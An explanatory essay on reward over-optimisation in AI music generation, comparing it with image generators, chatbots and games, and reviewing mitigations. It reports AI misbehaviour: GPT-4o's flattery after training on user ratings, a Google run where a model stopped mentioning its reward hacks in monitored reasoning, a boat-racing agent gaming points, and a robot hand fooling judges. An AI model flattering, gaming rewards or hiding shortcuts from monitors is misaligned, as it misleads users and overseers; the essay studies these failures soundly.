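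The penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy achieves as high an average reward as you like while staying as close as you like to the base model. Such a policy can work by very occasionally producing a piece with an extreme reward. Suppose the base model writes a certain piece once in a million times, and that piece scores 1,000 purely by mistake. A policy that writes it 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains 10 points of average reward for a divergence of only about 0.08. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take a divergence of at least 50. A hundred pieces from the policy in this example would include about one bizarre piece, so their average quality would hardly differ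 from the base model's.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models for text and found none, even when they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence from that search was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Music reward models may behave differently, but a scorer trained on a ten-point scale probably has little room for enormous errors. A ceiling on the score rules out the catastrophic case but not the decline in the table above, where no buzzing piece scored more than 10.

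The penalty is also weak against faults the starting model already has. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can be enough to concentrate probability on an exploit that the model already produces fairly often. A base model that tends to get stuck on one note, as *Sequence Tutor*'s did, has to diverge only slightly to do it all the time.

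### Slower gains or a real decline

Whether quality rises or falls as β gets smaller turns out to depend on a single quantity. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use the formula for the best policy to show that the slope of average quality has the same sign as

covariance(quality, reward), among the pieces the policy writes now

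A little more optimisation improves the music if the higher-scoring of the policy's current pieces tend to be better, and harms it if they tend to be worse, regardless of how score and quality covaried among the base model's pieces.

This explains why the three examples behave differently. With bell curves, lowering β shifts the averages but leaves the covariance at 0.3, so quality never falls. In the appeal-and-form example, the covariance is positive while a is below 0.5 for most pieces and turns negative once a is above 0.5 for most of them. In the buzz example, the covariance turns negative when buzzing pieces become common among pieces that are otherwise better than average.

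When the reward is quality plus random error that is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, theory therefore predicts only that quality will improve more slowly. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if quality has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β shrinks. Wahi notes that an error that adds the same amount to every piece has no effect, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Music can get worse when the predicted rating misses an attribute that competes with the ones it rewards, or when prediction errors become more common as the policy changes. If the errors are heavy-tailed but unrelated to quality, very hard selection returns quality to the base model's average. Quality can fall below that average if the largest errors also fall on the worst pieces. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which selecting for ever higher scores drives quality to its minimum. In their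 example, quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, because of how they tied the size of the errors to quality. The outcome therefore depends on both the tail and which pieces the errors fall on.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for best-of-n selection and similar methods: quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They state that quality never changes direction more than once, for any bounded measure of it, but this seems too general. If average quality rises and falls several times as the score increases, because the reward model has several faults, the curve can have several peaks. A developer who sees quality fall therefore can't be sure that it won't recover, or that a later rise will last.

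Choi and colleagues also offer a way to forecast the start of the curve before any training. For a small divergence d, the gain in quality is roughly

A·√d + B·d

where A depends on the correlation between reward and quality, and B on whether the pieces with unusually high or low scores are better than average. In the bell-curve example, A is √2 × 0.3, or 0.42, and B is zero. A negative B means that the gains level off sooner, not that quality will eventually fall. The researchers estimated both numbers from texts that several people had rated, including summaries and translations, and the forecasts beat those that used A alone. When they actually trained a model, the gain was about half of what the ideal policy would have achieved at the same divergence. The forecast covers only gentle optimisation, so it couldn't have predicted what happened to SMART after 1,000 steps.

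### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring a whole curve with human listeners would take a huge number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model for text in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models.

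As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d now standing for the square root of the divergence, the true score followed

d·(p − q·d) for best-of-n selection

d·(p − q·log d) for reinforcement learning

where p and q are constants fitted to each experiment. With made-up values of 1 for p and 0.2 for q, best-of-n selection gains most at d = 2.5, where the true score is up by 1.25, and is back at the base model's level at d = 5. The divergence of best-of-n selection is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so that peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

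They explain that random noise lowers p, which slows the gains but would never by itself make the true score fall. They attribute most of q, and so the decline, to the reward model's failures on outputs unlike its training data. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than guessing.

At any given divergence, a policy trained with the widely used KL penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but no higher true score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

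Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and Bai (2023) found that optimising an imperfect reward often produced this pattern across a wide range of simulated environments. Jonason and colleagues cite this work for the critical point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the second formula also fits DPO and related methods, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as best-of-n selection drew on more candidates.

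*Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning with rewards based on lists of grading criteria. A model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a separate, harder medical test around step 240. By step 600, its test score had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data helps. They used a stronger stand-in for the human, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of

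the smaller of log(number of comparisons) and the divergence allowed

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of the logarithm by only 40%, and doubling 300,000 adds another 3%. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, even when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. The formula also implies that the safe amount of divergence from the base model grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a few thousand ratings of piano clips allow only modest divergence.

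None of these curves comes from music, though Cideron and colleagues reported over-optimisation in MusicRL. A curve measured with real listeners would still miss part of the problem, because Gao and colleagues point to a second gap, between the labels people give and what they actually want. In music, this is the gap between a rating and the quality of the piece. If this gap matters, quality could peak while listeners' own ratings, as well as the predicted ones, are still rising.

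## Where else has optimising a stand-in gone wrong in the same way?

Optimising a stand-in has gone wrong in much the same way in image generators, chatbots, video games and the music business.

| Case | Target | Proxy | What raised the proxy | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Good pictures that fit the request | Predicted ratings or preferences | Garish colours, unrequested people, fine noise | They looked at the pictures and compared several scorers |
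| GPT-4o, 2025 | Helpful answers | Users' thumbs up and down, among other signals | Flattery | Complaints and usage after release |
| A Google training run, 2026 | No shortcuts | No mention of shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Silence about shortcuts | They compared the reasoning with the solutions |
| A boat-racing game, 2016 | Winning the race | Points | Circling in a lagoon | They watched it play |
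| Pop songs | Songs people want to hear | Listeners who don't skip | Shorter introductions | A researcher timed them |
| Streaming services | Music people listen to | Play counts | Fake plays | The services looked for fraud |

### Image generators

Images are the closest case to music. Nobody can write down what makes an image good either, so developers train generators on predictions of people's judgments. The widely used Aesthetic Score is a small network that predicts how highly people would rate an image's looks, regardless of the prompt. PickScore and HPS were trained on people's choices between images, and ImageReward on expert annotations. Researchers can train a generator on one of these predictors and use the others to check whether the images really improved.

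In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image generator, with different reinforcement learning methods until each copy's Aesthetic Score was close to 6. These are the results for two existing methods, DDPO and TDPO, and for the team's own.

| Measure | Before training | DDPO | TDPO | The team's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
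| Aesthetic Score (the reward) | 5.51 | 6.00 | 6.07 | 5.97 |
| ImageReward | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.998 |
| HPS | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.278 |
| PickScore | 21.29 | 20.99 | 21.31 | 21.56 |
| Variety (LPIPS) | 0.646 | 0.601 | 0.517 | 0.653 |

With TDPO, Aesthetic Score rose by about half a point, but ImageReward and HPS clearly dropped and variety fell by a fifth. PickScore hardly moved, so a researcher who checked only PickScore would have missed the damage. The team's own method, which changes the reward as the image takes shape, reached nearly the same Aesthetic Score and avoided most of these losses, so the damage that comes with a given gain can depend heavily on the training method. Even the team's method began to degrade the images somewhat late in training, once the Aesthetic Score had passed about 7.

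Some methods adjust the random noise from which the generator makes each picture, rather than the generator itself. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, found that when they raised Aesthetic Score this way without any constraint, HPS and ImageReward fell steadily and the pictures developed cartoon-like faults. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) reports a much better result from forcing the adjusted noise to keep the statistical properties of ordinary random noise. Aesthetic Score rose from 5.99 to 8.91, while PickScore (on a different scale here) went from 0.219 to 0.220 and the pictures remained varied. PickScore failed to detect TDPO's damage, but the other held-out scorers showed no significant loss here either. This is good evidence that aesthetic score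 can rise a lot without pictures getting worse by other measures.

The harm can also appear late in training. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator only on CLIP, which measures how well an image fits its caption. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and a human-preference score called HP was down just 0.05%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3% and HP was down 4.4%.

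CLIP predicted people's choices between images only 60% of the time, about as often as MusicRL's reward model predicted users' choices between music clips. Ba and colleagues argue that weak scorers like these are easier to hack. MusicRL still improved with its reward model, but its developers trained it against that model only briefly.

A drop in a held-out score is only indirect evidence that people would like the pictures less, because these scorers are proxies too. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked at the pictures themselves. They trained a small generator, Janus-Pro, on HPS, and its colours became vivid and then unrealistically saturated. Shortly after step 1,200, its scores began to collapse. Training on rewards for matching the request gave simpler scenes with less variety. Every reward they tried produced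 structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as faulty and the other as clean. Aesthetic Score rated the clean image higher in 42% of pairs and HPS did so in 53%, where chance would give 50%. Training a generator on either score therefore does little to discourage faults such as extra limbs.

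But HPS training also raised the generator's scores on a separate benchmark, from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism and from 0.24 to 0.30 for consistency. The faults seem to have come with real improvements, at least at the stage of training that the benchmark measured, so a model that has hacked its reward in some respects can still be better overall than the model it started from.

Some of the hacks have close musical equivalents. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), the prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, a later version of HPS, added an unrequested person and still got a high score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also reports unrequested people late in training, along with a drift towards animation. The image scorers had probably learned that pictures with people tend to win. Similarly, TuneJury's bias towards singing led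 its generator to add voice-like noises to instrumental music.

*Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, from a test of a method that calculates which small changes to the starting noise will raise PickScore fastest. In 30 steps, one picture's score rose from 21.81 to 25.07 while the picture broke down into unnatural noise patterns. By comparison, choosing the best of 200 ordinary images from the same generator raised the average score from 21.16 to 23.77. A method that follows the scorer's calculations can apparently reach faults in the scorer that selection seldom finds. The WanSong team's warning that ReFL is easy to hack fits this, because ReFL also works backwards through the scorer to adjust the generator.

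More data hasn't solved the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes on images from more than 100 generators. That is about 17 times as many votes as MusicRL had. Its developers still combine the reward model with separate scores for how well an image follows the request and a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking they have seen.

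### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains the chatbot on a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

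This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so they are a likely contributor but not a proven cause. The same problem could arise in music. Adding a listener-pleasure reward to an existing mix reduces the relative weight of every other reward, including any that was preventing a fault nobody had thought to measure.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests found no problems, though none of them specifically measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction over the experts' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

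The trial couldn't have been much of a safeguard, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same during testing. Similarly, a music listening test in which people compare short clips once can show whether a reward model mispredicts what such listeners prefer, but not whether one hearing of a short clip was a poor basis for the reward.

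In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The equivalent for music would be to ask people to rate a piece again after their tenth hearing.

### Shortcuts taken in silence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as passing a test without solving the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

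Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who read only the reasoning would therefore have thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

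If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although Google analysed a small run that wasn't part of any production model.

Music models that generate audio or notation directly produce no written reasoning, but a developer can make the same mistake with any fault detector. Suppose a program flags tunes that repeat a bar exactly, and training penalises every flag. The policy can learn to avoid flags by writing more varied tunes or by changing one note in each repetition. The developer then needs another way to check for repetition, since the detector has become part of the reward.

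### A boat going in circles

In the best-known example from games, OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it with the game's points. As Clark and Amodei explain in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not directly by making progress in the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored on average about 20% more than human players.

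OpenAI had assumed that points would track progress in the race. That is probably true for human players, who try to finish because they know what a race is.

### Short introductions and fake plays

Human musicians can also optimise for a proxy. Streaming services make it easy to skip a song, and on Spotify a play has to last at least 30 seconds to count. An artist who wants to be paid therefore has a reason to get to the vocals or the hook quickly.

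Léveillé Gauvin (2018), in *Drawing listener attention in popular music*, measured 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found that the average introduction shrank from more than 20 seconds to about 5. Streaming can't explain all of the change, because Spotify only reached the United States in 2011. CD players and car radios had already made it easy to skip a song, and fashions change for other reasons too.

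It's also unclear whether this counts as a failure. Many great songs start with the voice, and the study measured the length of introductions, not whether the songs had become worse. Music might become less varied, though, if slow openings that reward patience no longer get a chance.

A generative model trained on skips would face the same pressure much more directly, because training would adjust every opening it writes. It could get most of its reward from the opening bars. Slider ratings have nearly the opposite weakness, because they don't directly reward those bars.

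Stream counts are a stand-in that fake plays can raise without any change to the music. Deezer, a French streaming service, reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If that rate still held, genuine listening to AI-generated tracks could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

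Fraudsters fake streams for the royalties, and they don't need anyone to enjoy the track. A developer who used raw play counts as a reward would train a model to sound like whatever the fraudsters had uploaded. Predicting play counts more accurately wouldn't help, because the counts themselves are false. Deezer can at least check whether a stream came from a real listener, which is a question of fact, but there is no equivalent check on whether a real listener's high rating was deserved.

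### Who can tell that the music got worse?

Anyone watching the boat can see that it isn't racing, because the race has a finish line. Viewers don't need to agree about anything else to recognise the failure, and they had no part in awarding the points. With music trained on ratings, the people who could notice a decline are the same people whose judgements supplied the reward. If they rate the new music higher, it isn't obvious who is entitled to say it got worse.

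Training on human judgments has gone wrong in robotics too. When OpenAI announced Christiano and colleagues' method in 2017, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the judges as if it was grasping the object. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking puts such "camera-angle hacks" in the same class as cases in which a system tampers with the tests or records that people use to check it.

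A second camera would show whether the hand is holding the object, and the judges would then change their minds. Listeners can test for some faults in music in a similar way. If they preferred a clip because it was louder, they can compare the clips again at equal volume. They can also play a clip ten times to find out whether they tire of it. But no such test can show that a worn-out chord progression is worse than a fresh one when listeners prefer the worn-out one every time.

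The GPT-4o case is closer to generative music, because users liked the version that turned out to be a mistake. OpenAI could overrule them partly because it had already published a document, the Model Spec, instructing its models not to flatter people. A music company could publish a rule against clichés, but it would have trouble defining a cliché, and listeners who enjoy them could fairly object that the company was imposing its own taste.

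How far the comparison holds therefore depends on what makes music good. If quality is nothing more than liking, a policy that makes listeners like the music more hasn't failed, but if Hume or Meyer is right, it can fail even when every rater loves the music.

Disagreement also makes a decline harder to detect. Ten viewers are plenty to detect a flaw like an extra limb if 95 people in 100 object to it. But if 55 listeners in 100 prefer the older version of a music model, it takes about 400 comparisons for that lead to be twice its standard error. Nor can anyone show that the 45 who prefer the newer version are mistaken.

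Failure does less harm in music than in chatbots. OpenAI worried that a flattering chatbot could affect people's mental health, make them emotionally dependent or encourage risky behaviour. A dull song wastes three minutes at most, and the listener can turn it off. Developers can therefore release an imperfect music model and learn from the response, which would be too risky with a chatbot people consult about their health.

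Turning the music off works less well when the problem is sameness, because each track may be pleasant enough to leave on, and a listener may take months to notice that they all sound alike. It also doesn't help people in a shop who didn't choose the music, or musicians who lose royalties to fake plays.

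## What can be done when quality cannot be written down?

Developers can keep the model's output close to human music, combine several rewards, collect richer judgements or change what they ask people. In blind tests, people have preferred music from models tuned in the first two ways to music from the untuned models. There is less evidence for the other two. With any of these approaches, somebody still has to choose the examples, the measures or the judges.

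### An accompanist that played safe

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* describes a program that plays chords along with a live musician, without knowing what the musician will play next. Training a model only to imitate published songs prepares it badly for this, because those songs contain few examples of guessing wrong and recovering. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning.

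One project based its reward on music rather than ratings. It trained one kind of scorer to match melodies with their own chords, and another to tell real pairs of melody and chords from randomly mixed ones. It also deducted points for faults such as long silences or playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

A policy trained this way learns to use a few safe chords that fit almost any melody. A musician who played with ReaLchords, an earlier system of this type, said it "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords also satisfies the rule against repeating one.

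The existing KL penalty didn't prevent this. But its weight was only 0.001, so a divergence of 100 lowered the policy's reward by a tenth of a point, and the researchers don't report any runs with a heavier penalty. A stronger one might have preserved more variety, though perhaps with worse harmony.

Their solution, GAPT, adds a *discriminator*, a network that reads a chord sequence and estimates the probability D that it came from a real song and not from the policy. The policy earns an extra reward of

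−log(1 − D)

which is 0.69 when the discriminator is undecided and 2.3 when it is 90% sure that the chords are real. Both networks keep learning, so a trick that fools the discriminator today may fail tomorrow. If the discriminator learns too fast, however, it rejects everything and the policy can't tell which of its attempts was better. After a warm-up period, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator only when the policy's recent extra reward averaged more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

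This encourages variety because safe chords earn less extra reward as the policy overuses them. If a progression has probability p in real songs and q in the policy's output, a perfect discriminator gives D = p/(p + q), and the extra reward is log(1 + p/q). That reward is only 0.1 for a progression that the policy plays ten times as often as real songs do, compared with 2.4 for one that it plays a tenth as often.

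The researchers tested the systems on melodies from the collections used in training and from a new one. In the table, harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the chord. Variety is the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct patterns in a set of outputs.

| System | Harmony | Variety | Harmony, new collection | Variety, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
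| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored variety almost to the level of real songs without reducing harmony. The advantage held when the researchers repeated the training from three random starting points and when they switched to another reinforcement learning algorithm.

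Twelve experienced musicians then played with ReaLchords, GAPT and the imitation-only model without knowing which was which. They played a set melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised while seeing the upcoming chords. On average, they rated GAPT highest for how quickly it adapted, how much control they felt they had, and how well the harmony matched. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation and control, but not for harmony.

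This is good evidence for the whole system, but weaker evidence for the discriminator. ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and lacked a separate bonus for less predictable output. The musicians didn't play with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator.

The same formula could discourage originality. A progression that never occurs in the training songs has p = 0, so it earns log 1 = 0 however good it sounds. The training songs were pop and folk, so a discriminator would probably mark down Debussy's parallel ninth chords as fakes. When the researchers doubled the weight of the discriminator reward, harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and variety fell slightly.

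### Resembling a set of exemplars

The discriminator still judges one sequence at a time. Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGON*, developed a method that can also reward a whole set of clips for resembling a set of exemplars. A pretrained network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the reward compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. If each clip had only one number, the distance to minimise would be

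(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the number is tempo, and the exemplars average 110 beats a minute with a standard deviation of 20. A model that writes everything at 110 matches the average, but its distance from the exemplars is still 0 + 20², or 400. Scoring clips one at a time could not reveal this lack of variety, because each clip has a normal tempo.

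A reward for a set doesn't show which clips contributed to it. To find out, Bai and colleagues' method generates two batches from the same prompts and treats the one closer to the exemplars as the better batch. Then, prompt by prompt, it swaps the two clips if that brings the better batch even closer. Training makes the clips that end up in the better batch more likely and the others less likely, much as in DPO.

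The method also accepts ordinary rewards for single clips, so these can be compared directly with rewards for whole sets. Training each clip to resemble the exemplars lowered variety by an average of 17.7%, while training the whole set to resemble them lowered it by 3.2%. Rewarding variety alone raised it by 41% but distorted the music. Bai and colleagues improved both variety and predicted listener ratings by alternating at random between rewarding one and rewarding the other.

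Twenty-one people compared two of the tuned models with the base model, using clips matched for loudness. The model trained on predicted ratings won 60.2% of the time. The other was trained without ratings, to make each clip resemble a collection of licensed music, and it won 61.0% of the time. The ratings predictor had scored their clips higher than the base model's in 85% and 78% of cases, respectively, so it overestimated both improvements.

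Bai and colleagues suggest that the first model did slightly worse because it overfitted the predictor. They may be right, but the 0.8-point gap is no evidence for this, because each result comes from 420 comparisons and has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The clips also lasted only five seconds, which is too short to judge musical form. Both models had trained on rewards for single clips, so the test didn't cover the set-based reward that protects variety.

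The choice of exemplars and the choice of network that compares them both matter a great deal. One model trained to match a public music collection moved closer to it in 83% of test samples, as measured by the network used in training. As measured by a second network, it moved further away in practically every sample. Similarity to the exemplars is therefore also a proxy, and somebody has to decide which features count. A designer who picks adventurous exemplars can get more adventurous music, but music unlike any of the exemplars will still lose reward.

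### Several rewards at once

Adding a reward for a neglected attribute means the policy loses reward when that attribute gets worse. This addresses the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified, that optimisation drives down whatever the reward leaves out. The first difficulty in adding the scores together is that they use different scales. CLAP, which scores how well the audio fits its caption, runs from 0 to 1, while most of Audiobox's production-quality scores fall between 5 and 7, so a plain sum would mostly reflect production quality.

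*SCORE* proposes subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation before combining them:

reward = α·(standardised caption fit) + (1 − α)·(standardised production quality)

The method starts generating many candidates, scores them while they are still partly noise, and copies the best with small changes, similar to how GenJam bred new phrases from its fitter ones. It doesn't train the generator. With α at 0.5, both rewarded scores rose by about 11%. Caption fit, which an audio language model checked separately, rose from 90.1% to 91.6%, although selecting for production quality alone had lowered it.

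The clips were general sounds rather than music, and no listeners judged them. Choosing the weight α also remains a matter of taste. Setting it to 0.25 improved production but loosened the fit to the caption, and setting it to 0.75 did the reverse.

*MR-FlowDPO* applies several rewards to music and includes a listening test. In the DPO pairs for its main experiment, the winning clip had to beat the loser on caption fit, production quality and a new measure of consistency, with a large lead on at least one and a moderate lead on the other two. This prevents a clip that ignores the request from winning because it sounds beautiful.

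The consistency measure uses a network trained to sort moments of music into 1,024 types. A clip scores well if the network assigns each moment to one type with high confidence. Silence and noise also scored very well, so the team excluded clips with suspiciously high consistency.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted enjoyment | Caption fit | Unsteadiness of tempo | Distance from real music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
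| None | 6.90 | 0.33 | 7.77 | 0.78 |
| Caption fit | 7.21 | 0.38 | 8.40 | 1.04 |
| Caption fit and production quality | 7.47 | 0.35 | 8.06 | 1.99 |
| All three | 7.55 | 0.37 | 6.00 | 1.76 |

Training on caption fit alone made the tempo less steady, and the consistency reward made it steadier than it was before training. But a steadier tempo isn't always better, since a pianist who deliberately slows down before a cadence would do worse on this measure than a drum machine. Even with three rewards together, the tuned model's output was more than twice as far from real music as the base model's.

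Paid annotators compared 100 pairs of clips, with five judgements per pair. Against its own base model, the smaller tuned model won 25 percentage points more often than it lost overall, and 20 points more often for musicality, with margins of error of about 12 points. A larger model improved by about 17 points on both. These new listeners therefore preferred the tuned models to their base models, but they judged the smaller one close to a tie with MusicGen overall, although its predicted enjoyment score had been higher (7.18 against 6.72).

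### Why agreement among scorers proves little

A developer could also use many scorers for the same quality and average them. This works well if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for J scorers whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate at ρ on average:

variance of the average error = σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

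If each scorer's error has variance σ² = 1 and the errors are independent, averaging 100 scorers reduces the variance to 0.01. If the errors correlate at 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces it to 0.6 and averaging 100 reduces it only to 0.505, about the same as averaging two independent scorers.

Search makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab prove that, when large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the winner of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

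√(2 × variance × log K)

apart from any fixed offset that applies equally to every candidate. For 1,000 candidates, the limit is 3.7 with one scorer and 0.37 with 100 independent scorers, but 2.6 with 100 scorers whose errors correlate at 0.5.

Comparing scores doesn't reveal an error that all the scorers share. Suppose three scorers all give a song 7. Its quality may be 7, or it may be 6 and all three may have added a point because the song has singing. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases, so the developer needs some outside evidence of quality.

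Theory about training leads to the same conclusion. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if scorers' errors are unbiased, training on their average score approaches the result of training on the true reward as more scorers are added, but if the scorers share a bias, it approaches the result of training on the biased reward.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports that in experiments on language models, using groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made some of the same errors. Groups worked better when their members had been trained differently from the start, rather than only in the final stage.

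Music scorers can easily make the same errors. If they were all trained on ratings of short clips heard once, they could all rate a shapeless piece as excellent. Adding one scorer trained on whole songs would help more than ten more of the same kind.

### A critic that writes before it scores

In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer that takes a complete song, writes a critique and then scores the song on coherence, memorability, natural vocal phrasing, clear structure and overall musicality. Writing the critique first is meant to make the model organise information from several minutes of music before it scores the song.

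They had expert scores for 2,399 songs but no expert critiques, so they created critiques in stages:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro received each training song and its expert scores, and wrote a critique to match.
2. Pairs of music experts checked every critique and sent back the ones that made unsupported claims.
3. A smaller audio model learned to write similar critiques without seeing the scores.
4. That model wrote its own critiques of the training songs, and learned to predict the experts' scores from the song and the critique together.

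On 200 held-out songs, the scorer's average squared error was 0.232, compared with 0.500 for a version that didn't use critiques. The critiques clearly affect the scores, because accuracy fell when Zhuang and colleagues gave the scorer a critique of a different song. But they hardly changed the ranking, since the rank correlation with the experts was about 0.88 with or without them. Most of the improvement came from spreading the scores over a more realistic range.

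The advantage also nearly disappeared in predicting the public's choices. On 733 pairs from a music arena, MuseCritic chose the winner 71.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for an existing scorer that writes no text, a difference of four pairs.

Zhuang and colleagues used MuseCritic to train a small song generator. All nine automatic measures improved, by 0.01 to 0.15 points. Predicted musicality rose from 3.84 to 3.89 out of 5. Training with the version of MuseCritic that had no critiques raised it to 3.87. This kind of group-based training depends mainly on which songs in a group score higher, which may be why better-calibrated scores added so little.

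No new listeners judged the songs. Five of the nine measures come from SongEval, the same collection of expert ratings that MuseCritic was trained on, so they aren't independent evidence. Experts did judge the critiques, and a majority accepted 96 out of 100. This shows that the critic usually describes a song sensibly, but not that the generator learned to write better songs. A listening test would be the obvious way to check that.

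### Working out what a listener values

Psychologists have found that people often can't see the real causes of their judgements, and that analysing their reasons can change what they pay attention to. A machine-written critique avoids this problem because people don't have to explain their preferences. *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026) cites these findings and proposes asking people only for rankings and having a language model infer the reasons.

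In each round, the model generates three hypotheses about what the rater likes and writes a short piece to test each one. The rater ranks the three pieces together with the best one so far. Every five rounds, the model writes a description of the rater's apparent criteria and uses it to guide its next attempts. The description is in plain words, so a person could read and correct it.

The experiment used 16 simulated raters and no people. Each was a formula that gave higher scores to features such as very low notes, a tempo of 150 beats a minute or rising melodies. After 20 rounds, the system had closed 52% of the gap between the starting piece and a perfect score. A simpler method, which generated 60 varied pieces without feedback and kept the best, closed 62%.

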